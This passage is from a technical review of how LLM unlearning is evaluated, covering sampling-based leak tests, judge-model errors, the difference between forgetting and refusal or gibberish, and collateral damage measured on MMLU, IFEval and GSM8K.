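Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next answer reveals the fact. With six right answers out of 200, the 95% limit is about 5.8%. They applied this to the Harry Potter model and counted any answer containing the relevant keyword as a leak. Greedy answers suggested that the model had forgotten, but the limit was above 10% for 38% of the questions. A high limit can also result from having few samples. With no leaks in 20 answers, the limit is still 14%.

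A model can give a wrong greedy answer even though it retains the fact, because a single unlikely token may be all it needs to begin the correct answer. *Leak@k* uses the example of a news article that mentions the £45.50 fee for a driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 18%. When it chose that digit and continued correctly, it gave the final digit a probability of 86%. These figures come from only two leaked answers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

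Averaging over samples can hide how sampling changes the results for individual questions. On TOFU, an NPO model revealed the answer to 19% of questions under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its sampled responses revealed the answer. These rates are close because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled out. On questions that looked safe under greedy decoding, 10.7% of sampled responses revealed the answer, while on questions where greedy decoding revealed it, only 62.4% did.

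Repeated sampling needs a comparison with a model that never learned the facts, and TOFU can provide one. The table shows the average chance that at least one sampled answer to a question implies the correct answer.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the facts, no unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Never taught the facts | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| After RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

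The NPO model's score of 0.745 overstates how much it still knows, because a model that was never taught the facts reaches 0.622 (third row). That model can score so high because some of TOFU's answers are easy to guess, and because 128 attempts give the judge 128 chances to make a mistake. A judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers will accept at least one of 128 wrong answers about 72% of the time. The evidence for leftover knowledge is the 12-point gap between the two models.

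*Leak@k* proposes a method, RULE, that lowers the score far below that of that untaught model. RULE repeatedly samples the model's answers and expands the forget data with the ones that leak. The resulting model avoids right answers that an ignorant model would sometimes guess, much as a multiple-choice score can fall below the ignorance floor. RULE also selects leaks for training with the same kind of score that the evaluation uses, so an independent judge would be a useful check.

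On WMDP, *Leak@k* reports that an RMU model leaked almost nothing in its written answers at cautious sampling settings, but at looser settings it leaked more as more answers were sampled. The paper doesn't compare the RMU model with a model that never learned the material. The filtered models released by O'Brien and colleagues could be used for that comparison.

Sampling settings strongly affect whether a model leaks what it was meant to unlearn. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads its choices, and a cut-off called top-p excludes the least likely tokens. On TOFU, raising the temperature made little difference with a strict cut-off, but loosening the cut-off allowed leaks even at a low temperature. A developer should test at the settings users will get, or at the loosest settings users can choose.

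One right answer in fifty attempts matters more if the user can identify it. Someone who can easily check each answer, for example by running code, benefits from a single success. A user who can't check would probably believe "the ribosome" if the model gave that answer most often. It therefore makes sense to report both the chance of a right answer on one attempt and the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts.

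Qian and colleagues have since included Scholten and colleagues' sampling in their benchmark. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling covers only fixed prompts, so it can't show what the model would write if the user phrased the question differently.

### Prompts, example answers and judges

Thaker and colleagues argue that sensitivity to wording matters more in unlearning tests than in other language-model tests, where it mostly adds noise, because forgetting has to hold for every ordinary wording of a question. An evaluator should report the results for each wording as well as the average.

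Example answers in the prompt also affect the score. Fan and colleagues put two in every prompt to show the expected format, so that a badly formatted reply would be less likely to count as forgetting. This is sensible, but examples can also change how often the model complies. In Ronchetti's tests, putting one harmless question and answer before the hazardous request raised the base model's compliance from 17.9% to 37.4%, while putting four lowered it to 16.0%. The unlearned model's compliance was 1.5% with no examples, 15.8% with one and 10.4% with four. The measured reduction is therefore 91%, 58% or 35%, depending on the number of examples, which a summary might not mention.

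The scoring method is another source of error. Counting shared words is unreliable when reference answers are whole sentences. In an example from *Leak@k*, the correct answer was that a fictitious author mainly writes historical fiction, but the model replied that she writes fantasy. The reply scored 0.8 out of 1 for word overlap because everything except the genre matched. An entailment model and a language-model judge both correctly gave it zero.

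Entailment models can also accept too much. Another reference answer describes an author who writes about leadership, focusing on personal growth, professional development and organisational effectiveness. The entailment model accepted a reply that never mentioned organisations. The reply reveals the author's genre, so accepting it may be reasonable, but the reply doesn't strictly imply the reference answer.

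*Leak@k* grades WMDP answers on a three-point scale. The middle grade is for answers that contain relevant knowledge but don't directly support the right answer. Counting these as leaks would catch partial help, but it would also penalise a model for ordinary background biology. Evaluators should decide how to treat middle-grade answers before seeing the results.

Agreement on averages, like that among Fan and colleagues' three judges, doesn't show that the judges are right. Two judges could each accept 16% of the answers but not the same ones, and all three could share a bias. Fan and colleagues did no human evaluation and list this as a limitation.

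A person can estimate the error by labelling a sample of answers. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share e of wrong ones, and accepts a share m overall, the true share of right answers is

$$p = \frac{m - e}{s - e}$$

Suppose m is 16% and s is 90%. Then p is about 13% if e is 5%, and 7.5% if e is 10%. Labelling 200 wrong answers would estimate an e of 5% with a standard error of about 1.5 points. These answers should come from the unlearned model and include fluent ones. Fan and colleagues' judges reliably reject the output of the four models that scored 0.00, but fluent mistakes are probably harder to catch.

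### Matching the format to the claim

| Claim | Test that fits it |
|---|---|
| The model can't pick the right answer from a few candidates | Letter scoring and cloze scoring |
| A user who asks once is unlikely to get the right answer | Written answers without options, averaged over samples at the settings users get |
| A user who asks repeatedly is unlikely to get the right answer | The chance of at least one right answer in k, compared with a model that never learned the material |
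| The model no longer reproduces the source texts | Completion of passages from those texts |
| The model no longer has the knowledge | Written answers and multiple choice, both no better than a model that never learned the material |

A company that keeps the model on its own servers may need only the claims about users, for which refusals count as success. Multiple choice is still relevant in that case because, as Ronchetti points out, someone who has narrowed a problem to a few possibilities could use such questions to find the right one.

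## Telling forgetting from refusal, gibberish and collapse

Most forget scores are based on the number of correct answers, so any other output counts as forgetting. A made-up answer, a refusal and a string of junk characters all lower the score equally, though they are very different evidence about what the model knows.

### Four answers to one question

In their SHRED paper, Hu and colleagues asked several unlearned models the TOFU question of when the fictitious author Rajeev Majumdar was born. TOFU's answer is June 9, 1951. The models' answers fell into four groups.

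| Outcome | Example answer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Still remembers | June 9, 1951, with a note that this is fictitious | RMU |
| Plausible wrong answer | August 12, 1971 | Retrained without the fact |
| Refusal | "I can't provide that information." | DPO |
| Nonsense | One Cyrillic token, about 60 times | Gradient ascent with retain training |

The model that was never taught the date made one up, so Hu and colleagues treat a plausible wrong answer as the natural result of forgetting. That fits TOFU, whose training examples always give a confident answer. A chatbot that has learned to admit ignorance might instead say it doesn't know. The best reference for forgetting is how the same kind of model handles ordinary questions it can't answer.

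Hu and colleagues measured forgetting by the average probability a model gives the right answer. Gradient ascent with retain training got the best possible score, 0.000, although the resulting model produced nonsense. Its general utility score was 0.625, slightly above the retrained model's 0.61. Someone who saw only these two scores would conclude that the model had forgotten everything it was meant to forget without losing general utility.

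Evaluators should also check whether an unlearned model's wrong answers are closer to the truth than those of a model never trained on the material. The NPO model gave a birth date of April 17, 1951, and the SHRED model gave March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count both as forgotten, but both have the right year. If plausible birth years span five decades, a blind guess would hit the right one about 2% of the time. However, one question is weak evidence, and the birth years in TOFU may cluster around mid-century.

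### How NPO and RMU reach the same wrong letter

Multiple-choice answers can't distinguish forgetting from refusal, gibberish or collapse. Fan and colleagues give an example from WMDP in which the correct answer is B. Models unlearned with NPO and with RMU both chose D. When they had to write an answer instead, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

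To see what lay behind the shared D, Fan and colleagues compared logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here z_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. NPO had pushed the logits of all four letters down to similar low values, far below those of some malformed tokens. RMU left the logits closer to the base model's but changed the order of the letters. These invented logits show the two patterns, with the probabilities calculated as if the five listed tokens were the whole vocabulary:

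| Token | Base model | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 5.0 | 16 |
| B (right) | 20 | 4.8 | 17 |
| C | 15 | 4.9 | 15 |
| D | 17 | 5.2 | 18 |
| Likeliest other token | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Letter scoring picks | B | D | D |
| Total probability of the letters | 99.8% | 0.001% | 97% |

Real RMU models are less tidy than the last column: in Jang and colleagues' test, described earlier, most replies didn't begin with a letter.

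Gu and colleagues explain why methods like NPO produce junk. The log-probability of a token y is

$$\log P(y) = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

so training can reduce it either by lowering the token's own logit or by raising the logits of unrelated tokens. Raising a few junk tokens makes every forget passage less probable at once. Gu and colleagues add that the NPO loss, like that of gradient ascent, has no limit. That isn't right, because the NPO loss can't fall below zero. But NPO's brake only controls how far training goes and doesn't stop the model from taking the junk-token route.

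Entropy also depends on which tokens are included. In the NPO column, the four letters are almost equally likely, so entropy over them is near its maximum, which looks like real uncertainty. Over the whole vocabulary, however, the same model puts nearly all its probability on a junk token. Gu and colleagues found very low first-token entropy after gradient ascent and NPO. An evaluator should therefore report entropy over the full vocabulary as well as over the letters.

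### Low scores with bad text, or with the right answer

Scores for written answers can fail in the same way. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, a small Llama model repeated "always" after gradient ascent on TOFU when asked what a fictitious author's parents did for a living. It scored 0.00 on all three usual measures: the probability of the reference answer, word overlap with it, and a "truth ratio" that compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers. A larger Llama model gave the same output when asked which ancient city the Acropolis is in, so the method had caused general collapse.

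NPO produced the opposite problem. The small model correctly answered "She mainly writes in English" when asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. But the three scores had dropped from 0.98, 1.00 and 0.63 to 0.06, 0.20 and 0.34, largely because the reference answer is a longer sentence with different wording.

English is an easy guess, so this example is weak evidence of memory. The larger model gave much stronger evidence after NPO, when it named "The Village That Vanished" in response to a request for a book by Xin Lee Williams. A model without that knowledge would be very unlikely to produce the same title, but the probability score was only 0.17.

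The paper attributes this to a "squeezing effect". Probabilities must add up to one, so making one sentence less likely makes others more likely. The researchers sampled answers from the original model and found that the most likely fifth were closest in meaning to the reference answers. These paraphrases became more probable early in training under both gradient ascent and NPO. They stayed probable under NPO, but gradient ascent later suppressed them along with everything else. A method can therefore suppress the exact sentence it trained on while making a rewording of it more likely.

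### Wrong answers that still help

A wrong answer can also contain useful information. Suppose someone asks how hot an oven should be for sourdough, and the model gives the wrong temperature but correctly recommends a covered pot and plenty of steam. A grader who checks only the temperature would record a failure.

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested for this on WMDP-Bio. They removed the answer options so that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, had to write its own answers. One judge model sorted the answers into right, refused and wrong. Three judge models then checked the answers for "actionable" content, such as procedures, quantities or materials that could contribute to a biological hazard. The table gives percentages of all answers.

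| Model | Right | Refused | Wrong | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.7 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 13.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 16.9 |
| Refusal training | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Lee and colleagues' own method, Token Inoculation, trains the model to answer hazardous questions after a special marker and to refuse them without it.

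NPO looks safer than RMU when judged by right answers, but slightly worse when judged by actionable content. The last column includes right answers, but even if the judges flagged every one of those, at least 14.4% of the NPO model's answers were flagged and not right. The gap between flagged and right answers is wider on the 142 questions where at least two judges considered the correct option actionable. The NPO model got one of these questions right, but the judges flagged 56 of its answers.

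These rates may be too high, because a flag from any one of the three judges was enough and Lee and colleagues report no human check. The judges also never saw the correct answer, so they could flag a detailed procedure that was false and useless to an attacker. The "wrong" column is ambiguous because it combines fluent mistakes with nonsense. Still, the result shows that wrong answers can be harmful.

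### Does the model admit that it doesn't know?

Perhaps the model should say that it doesn't know. Gu and colleagues take this view and call a made-up answer dishonest, whereas Hu and colleagues think successful unlearning should produce made-up answers. They disagree mostly about goals. A company deleting someone's records may want a model that behaves exactly as if it had never seen them. A doctor asking about a drug is better off with "I don't know" than with an invented side effect.

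Gu and colleagues' shuffled five-option test, described earlier, helps show whether a model's admission of ignorance is meaningful. The useful measure is how much more often the model picks "I don't know" than the irrelevant sentence about the weather.

| Model | Picks "I don't know" | Picks the weather | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 3.7% | 6.2 points |
| RMU | 18.3% | 15.5% | 2.8 points |
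| NPO | 19.2% | 17.7% | 1.6 points |

If each test used all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points for each of the two unlearned models, so the NPO difference could easily be noise and the RMU difference is borderline. The base model, which had the most knowledge, showed the clearest sign of choosing options by their meaning.

Written refusals were rare after RMU. A keyword detector flagged them in 1.4% of answers, compared with 1.9% for the base model. But when Gu and colleagues checked the detector against a judge model, it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of ordinary answers, so the true rates could both be zero.

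Further training to say "I don't know" raised the RMU model's refusal rate to 63%, but only about 41% of those refusals held when Gu and colleagues asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know. Their own method, ReVa, pushes the model's activations on forget texts toward those it has when it says it doesn't know. The ReVa model refused 61% of questions, and about three quarters of these refusals held. In a longer test, that share fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds. The ReVa model chose "I don't know" on fewer than 10% of multiple-choice questions, so how often it said this depended heavily on the question format.

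The follow-up is a yes-or-no question, and "yes" counts as consistent, so a model that says yes to everything would pass. Rewording half the questions so that "no" is the consistent answer ("Do you in fact know the answer?") would expose such a model.

### What a refusal is evidence of

Researchers disagree about whether a refusal should count as successful unlearning. Lee and colleagues think a company serving a model from its own computers should aim for refusal and leave the knowledge in place. They argue that a model can better separate hazardous from harmless questions if it knows the hazardous answers. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training material. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

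Their method also best illustrates why refusal is not evidence that knowledge has been removed. In a multiple-choice test, the Token Inoculation model refused 86% of WMDP-Bio questions and got 10% right. When the company's software supplied the marker, the same model got 80% right, compared with 79% for the base model, so all of the tested knowledge was still there. Gu and colleagues report a similar mismatch for a version of IDK training, which raised refusals from 5.9% to 15.0% of written answers but barely changed multiple-choice accuracy, from 71.1% to 70.7%.

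As with written answers generally, the claim decides how to count a refusal. It is a success if the developer claims only that users won't get help, provided it holds up when they rephrase or ask again. If the claim is that the knowledge is gone, it is missing data. If R is the share of right answers, F the share of refusals and N the share of nonsense, the share of questions the model could answer, K, lies somewhere in the range

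$$R \le K \le R + F + N$$

This assumes that right answers show knowledge and wrong answers show its absence. The true figure could be lower if some right answers were lucky guesses, or higher if some wrong answers concealed knowledge. For Token Inoculation in the written test, the range runs from 5% to 93%, even leaving out any nonsense among the wrong answers, and the forget score includes only the 5%.

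### Is gibberish on dangerous topics harmless?

Nonsense is a defensible output if a company controls access to the model and the nonsense appears only in reply to hazardous questions, because it can't help anyone build a weapon. The user gets no more from a reply like "@nate" than from a refusal.

But the defence holds only if the nonsense is reliable and confined to those questions, and a forget score shows neither. NPO can produce junk, yet the judges still flagged 16.9% of the answers from Lee and colleagues' NPO model. The damage also spread to written versions of MMLU's virology questions, where that model's share of right answers fell from 34.3% to 5.4% with no refusals. A nurse asking how a common virus spreads could get a useless answer and no explanation.

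Gibberish is no better than refusal as evidence that knowledge has been removed, because a model that can't write coherently about a topic may still contain the facts.

### A scheme for scoring every answer

An evaluator can replace the single forget score with a count of all four outcomes.

1. Collect written answers, without options, from the base model, the unlearned model and, if possible, a model that never learned the material. Use forget questions and harmless questions on neighbouring topics.
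2. Look for the right answer first, anywhere in the reply. Lee and colleagues looked for refusal phrases first, so a reply that apologised and then gave the fact would count as a refusal.
3. Sort the remaining replies. A reply that declines or admits ignorance is a refusal. A reply that makes no understandable claim about the question is nonsense, even if it is grammatical. Anything else is a wrong answer.
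4. Separately mark any reply that contains correct or useful detail, whichever group it is in. For hazardous topics, experts should do this privately.
5. Report every share for every model, along with the range for K.

In the invented results below, all four models would get the same forget score. The figures are percentages.

| Right | Wrong | Refused | Nonsense | Nonsense on neighbouring topics | Reading |
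|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Resembles a model that never learned the topic |
| 5 | 7 | 86 | 2 | 1 | Refuses; what it knows is unclear |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 85 | 2 | Can't write about the topic; what it knows is unclear |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 85 | 70 | Collapse well beyond the topic |

Only the first row supports a claim of forgetting, and it still needs the multiple-choice checks described earlier, because a model might have learned to give wrong answers to questions it can answer.

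Results tables need to report fluency on forget prompts separately from general utility. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* averages the two into one score, which makes it hard to tell which of them was damaged. Perplexity can miss repetition altogether, because after fifty copies of "always" the next one is easy to predict.

A judge model can do most of the sorting, but people should check its instructions and its labels. In the same paper, for example, unlearned answers are supposed to differ in meaning from the originals, but the printed prompt for rating similarity gives an answer with identical meaning a 5, marked as "success". A judge that followed this prompt would give a complete leak the top score.

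To check the labels, people can read perhaps 100 answers from each group the judge created. If the judge puts a share o_j of answers in group j, and people find that a share h_j of those contain the right answer, the corrected share of right answers is

$$R = \sum_j o_j h_j$$

A given error rate changes the result most when it occurs in the largest group of answers. Suppose the judge labels 4% of answers right and 90% nonsense. Human reviewers agree with all the "right" labels but find the right answer in 5 of 100 "nonsense" replies. Those add 4.5 points, so the corrected share is at least 8.5%, more than twice what the judge reported. With only 100 replies checked, the standard error of that addition is about 2 points, so an evaluator who wants a precise figure should check more of the "nonsense" replies.

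## Measuring what else the model lost

Unlearning can damage knowledge and skills that the developer meant to keep. Most papers check for this only with the MMLU average, which can hide damage to a few subjects or to the ability to write.

### How little one subject moves the average

MMLU has 14,042 questions, according to EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for evaluation software, and only 166 of them are on virology. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's virology accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, or from about 87 right answers to 43. The testing software that Li and colleagues used weights every question equally by default, as its documentation explains in lm-evaluation-harness' *groups and benchmarks*. The effect on the average was therefore

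$$\frac{166}{14{,}042} \times 26.5 \approx 0.31 \text{ points}$$

Even if the model had got every virology question wrong, the average would have fallen by only 0.62 points. Professional law has 1,534 questions, so a drop of about 3 points there would move the average as much as the fall in virology did. Weighting all 57 subjects equally would help only a little, because the fall in virology would then lower the average by 0.46 points.

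Li and colleagues report the subjects closest to the hazards for three models. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after RMU.

| Subject (questions) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU (14,042) | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Virology (166) | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security (100) | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
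| College biology (144) | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science (100) | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell by one point, or about 140 questions. Virology, computer security and college biology make up 3% of the exam but account for about 71 of those questions, half of the loss.

The smaller changes in the table may be noise. After unlearning, Mixtral answered three more college computer science questions correctly, and Zephyr-7B answered seven fewer college biology questions correctly. The standard error of the Zephyr-7B difference is more than 5 percentage points if the two accuracies are treated as independent. Accuracy in virology and computer security fell much more, and it fell in all three models.

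### Is the virology loss damage?

Li and colleagues count it as damage. They write that RMU "unlearns too much" because it removes introductory virology and computer security. O'Brien and colleagues leave virology out when they measure what their filtered models kept. They split MMLU into two scores:

- MMLU-No-Bio covers 53 of the 57 subjects and measures knowledge far from the texts they filtered out.
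- MMLU-HSC-Bio covers high-school and college biology, 454 questions in all, and measures biology that a model should keep.

Virology and medical genetics count toward neither score, because O'Brien and colleagues think their topics overlap too much with WMDP-Bio.

The split improves on the plain average because it scores ordinary biology separately. But a loss on the 266 excluded questions affects neither score. If results on high-school biology and medical genetics did not change under RMU, Zephyr-7B would lose about 0.7 points on MMLU-No-Bio and 1.5 on MMLU-HSC-Bio, and the method would look almost harmless.

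Leaving virology out makes sense for a score on which any fall should be unwelcome, but it doesn't show that losing virology is acceptable. MMLU's virology questions share a topic with WMDP-Bio, but many are much more basic. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, link most of them to a textbook on human virology and mention simple ones, such as identifying the description of a pandemic. A student nurse needs to know what a pandemic is, and it is hard to see how knowing this would help an attacker. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have the better case for much of the subject, though experts would have to sort the 166 questions to determine how much.

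If a filtered model, trained without most of the hazardous text, still does well on virology, removing hazardous knowledge doesn't require losing the introductory material. A poor score would be harder to interpret, because the filters also removed a lot of harmless biology text.

Many of the virology questions also contain errors. Gema and colleagues checked 100 questions from each MMLU subject and found errors in 57% of the virology sample, compared with an estimated 6.5% of MMLU as a whole. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the virology sample. Leading models scored 55% to 60% on virology overall but 86% to 93% on the questions without errors. Zephyr-7B's 52.4% was therefore already close to the highest score a model can get by knowing virology.

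The measured fall probably understates the loss for this reason. The leading models' scores imply that they were marked correct on roughly a third of the faulty questions. If Zephyr-7B was too, it must have answered about 78% of the sound questions correctly before RMU. A fall from there to chance would be about 50 points, nearly twice the 26.5 in the table. This is a rough estimate, since the annotators agreed less often about errors in virology than in subjects like formal logic.

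### Losses that fall between subjects

Virology is one small, faulty subject, so it can't show how far the damage spreads. *RippleBench* (2025) tests models on topics at increasing distances from those in WMDP-Bio, with 2,600 to 2,750 questions at each distance. It measures distance by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

The damage from ELM shrank smoothly with distance from the target, so a developer might reduce it by adding retain texts close to the target. Gradient ascent with retain training caused steep losses at every distance, as did TAR, which builds on RMU and aims to withstand later fine-tuning. This suggests that both methods harm the model generally.

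Any fixed set of questions can miss a loss that nobody anticipated. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a way to search for such losses. The method uses reinforcement learning to train a second model to write prompts that the unlearned model answers badly. A judge model rates the answers.

The search can find a loss but can't measure its size, because it keeps the prompts on which the unlearned model did worst. The base model would probably do better on those prompts even if the two models were equally capable overall. To measure the loss, an evaluator should write new questions on the topics the search turns up and give them to both models.

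A model may also react to the form of a request. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, takes patterns from the answers to be forgotten and asks for harmless text that follows them. These patterns include step-by-step solutions and the phrase "fill A with B", which could appear in a recipe. The same test would suit hazardous-knowledge unlearning, because a model trained to forget laboratory protocols might also get worse at writing recipes. It would complement the option-swap test described earlier, which checks for reactions to vocabulary.

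### Skills that multiple choice leaves out

A model can keep its knowledge of every subject and still lose the ability to use it in writing. Fan and colleagues therefore added two tests. IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a limit on length. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems that the model has to work through in writing. These are the scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning:

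| Test | Format | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 72 | 76 |
| MathQA | Multiple choice | 51 | 53 |
| IFEval | Written | 14 | 45 |
| GSM8K | Written | 0 | 90 |

MathQA also consists of mathematical word problems, and the NPO model chose the correct option almost as often as the RMU model did. It apparently retained much of its mathematical knowledge but could no longer write out a solution. It could still write some answers, since its entailment score on WMDP was 0.28, but those answers can be very short, and its writing may break down over several lines of working. A score of exactly zero could also mean that the grading software couldn't find the final number, so an evaluator should read some of the replies.

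The table shows that NPO harmed these skills far more than RMU did, but it gives no scores for the base model, so it doesn't show how much harm RMU did. RMU's 45% on IFEval could be a large drop or no drop at all.

Fan and colleagues describe the two methods' multiple-choice utility as comparable. That roughly fits Qwen2.5-14B, where the gap on MMLU is 4 points, but it doesn't fit their own figures for Llama 3 8B Instruct. In a test of quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely), they report that the unquantized model scored 46% on MMLU after NPO and 60% after RMU. That 14-point gap is almost 2,000 questions, which is too large to be noise.

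They don't explain the difference. Their description covers three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, MathQA and TruthfulQA, so the gaps on the last two may be smaller, or the figures may come from different runs. In Pal and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, given earlier, NPO also scored about 5 points below RMU on MMLU. MMLU scores therefore reflect some of NPO's damage but can greatly understate it.

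MMLU can also make a method look more damaging to the model's general abilities than it is. DPO, a refusal method, did no better on MMLU than methods like NPO, but its scores on IFEval and GSM8K stayed close to the base model's.

Li and colleagues had earlier found a similar mismatch with MT-Bench, in which a judge model, here GPT-4, rates a model's conversational replies from 1 to 10. Their comparison on Zephyr-7B includes SCRUB and LLMU, which uses gradient ascent.

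| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| After SSD | 50.2 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

The SCRUB model scored more than 10 points higher than the SSD model on MMLU, but it could barely hold a conversation, while the SSD model still gave moderately good replies. MMLU alone would therefore make SCRUB look much less damaging than SSD. The LLMU model kept nearly all of its hazardous biology score and still got the lowest possible rating for conversation.

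RMU lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.23 for Zephyr-7B, 0.13 for Mixtral and 0.06 for Yi. Li and colleagues interpret these drops as some real degradation, but they give no error bars, and drops this small could come from variation in the judge's scoring.

None of these writing tests focuses on the unlearned topics. Models trained with RMU do well on the tests but can produce nonsense when asked about hazardous subjects, so a good MT-Bench score doesn't show that a model can explain how a flu vaccine works.

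### A starting point that is already damaged

With TOFU and MUSE, researchers first have to teach a model the texts it will later forget. Fan and colleagues found that IFEval accuracy dropped substantially after this teaching, before any unlearning had taken place, which was one of their reasons for using WMDP instead.

Suppose a model scores 60% on IFEval originally, 45% after learning about TOFU's fictitious authors and 42% after unlearning them. A paper that compares only the last two scores would report a loss of 3 points, although the final model scores 18 points below the original.

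The taught model is the natural baseline for judging the unlearning step alone, but comparing against it can understate the damage unlearning does. Teaching may already have removed skills that unlearning would have damaged, and training on the retain set might repair some of that earlier loss while the forget loss does new damage. Comparing with a model retrained without the forgotten authors has the same problem, because that model also went through the teaching stage and has probably lost some of the same skills.

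It is therefore best to report scores for the original, taught and unlearned models. For hazardous knowledge there is usually no teaching stage, so the base model is the right comparison. A claim that a method "preserves utility" on TOFU is weak evidence that it would preserve the utility of a model in good condition.

### A small set of tests

An evaluator can cover most of these losses with six tests, chosen by distance from the target and by type of skill. Each test has to be large enough to detect a loss that would matter. If both models answer the same n questions, and a share d of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the smallest loss the test is likely to detect is about

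$$\Delta_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level. The table is for a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, under the assumption that a fifth of the answers change.

| Distance | Skill | Possible test | Questions | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Picking an answer | Ordinary virology, with a checked answer key | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
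| Near | Writing an explanation | Ordinary virology, without options | 500 | 5.6 points |
| Middle | Picking an answer | MMLU-HSC-Bio | 454 | 5.9 points |
| Far | Picking an answer | MMLU-No-Bio | 13,322 | 1.1 points |
| Far | Following instructions | Prompts like those in IFEval | 500 | 5.6 points |
| Far | Working through a problem | Problems like those in GSM8K | 1,000 | 4.0 points |

By the same formula, the smallest loss that MMLU's own virology questions could reliably detect is about 10 points, and for its computer security questions it is 12 or 13. These figures depend on an assumed share of changed answers, which is likely to be higher near the target. If half the answers changed, the smallest loss that the test with 1,000 virology questions could detect would rise from 4.0 points to 6.3. The evaluator can count the changed answers once the results are in.

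For a model that has unlearned cybersecurity, the near questions should cover ordinary system administration, and the middle questions should cover general programming. Computer security questions must then be removed from the far group, where O'Brien and colleagues' split would put them.

The evaluator should also publish the scores for all 57 MMLU subjects, which takes no extra work. About three would show a significant change at the 5% level by chance alone, so if one subject's score falls unexpectedly, the evaluator should test the model on new questions in that subject before drawing a conclusion.

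The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable in each row and use enough questions to detect it, because a small test can make a harmful method look safe. Detecting a 5-point loss takes about 630 questions if a fifth of the answers change. On the 454 biology questions, for example, a 3-point fall would not be statistically significant, but the true loss could be 7 points. A hospital that could accept a loss of no more than 5 points would not know whether to use the model.

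## Tuning methods, picking checkpoints and reporting uncertainty

A developer can make almost any unlearning method forget more by training for longer, taking larger training steps or giving the retain loss less weight. Each of these changes usually weakens some of the model's other abilities, so a row in a results table is a single point on a curve that runs from a barely changed model to a collapsed one.

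The first version of the WMDP paper reports two sets of results for SCRUB. In the main results, Zephyr-7B scores 45.2% on WMDP-Bio after SCRUB and 7.09 out of 10 for conversation on MT-Bench, close to the base model's 7.33. In the appendix, the scores after SCRUB are 43.4% and 1.43. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. It could be a mistake, or the two rows could come from different settings in their hyperparameter search. The WMDP-Bio scores are less than 2 points apart, but SCRUB appears to do little harm to conversational ability in one row and severe harm in the other.

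### Where on the curve to compare

Li and colleagues also plotted WMDP accuracy against MMLU accuracy for the settings they tried. Their own method came closest to combining low WMDP and high MMLU scores, so its advantage didn't depend on one lucky setting.

When the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much loss of usefulness the developer will accept. Fan and colleagues drew curves for RMU, DPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the base model. RMU had the better trade-off among settings that kept the model reasonably useful. SimNPO could push the forget score closer to zero, but with a larger loss of usefulness.

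Their forget score also favours SimNPO. It is the harmonic mean of multiple-choice accuracy and the entailment score, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Because lower forget scores are better, a good result on one format can hide a bad result on the other. A harmonic mean is better suited to metrics where higher is better, since one bad result then pulls the mean down. A model with 70% multiple-choice accuracy and an entailment score of 0.01 would get a forget score of 0.02, which looks like almost complete forgetting. Plotting a separate curve for each format would be better.

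### One setting for every method

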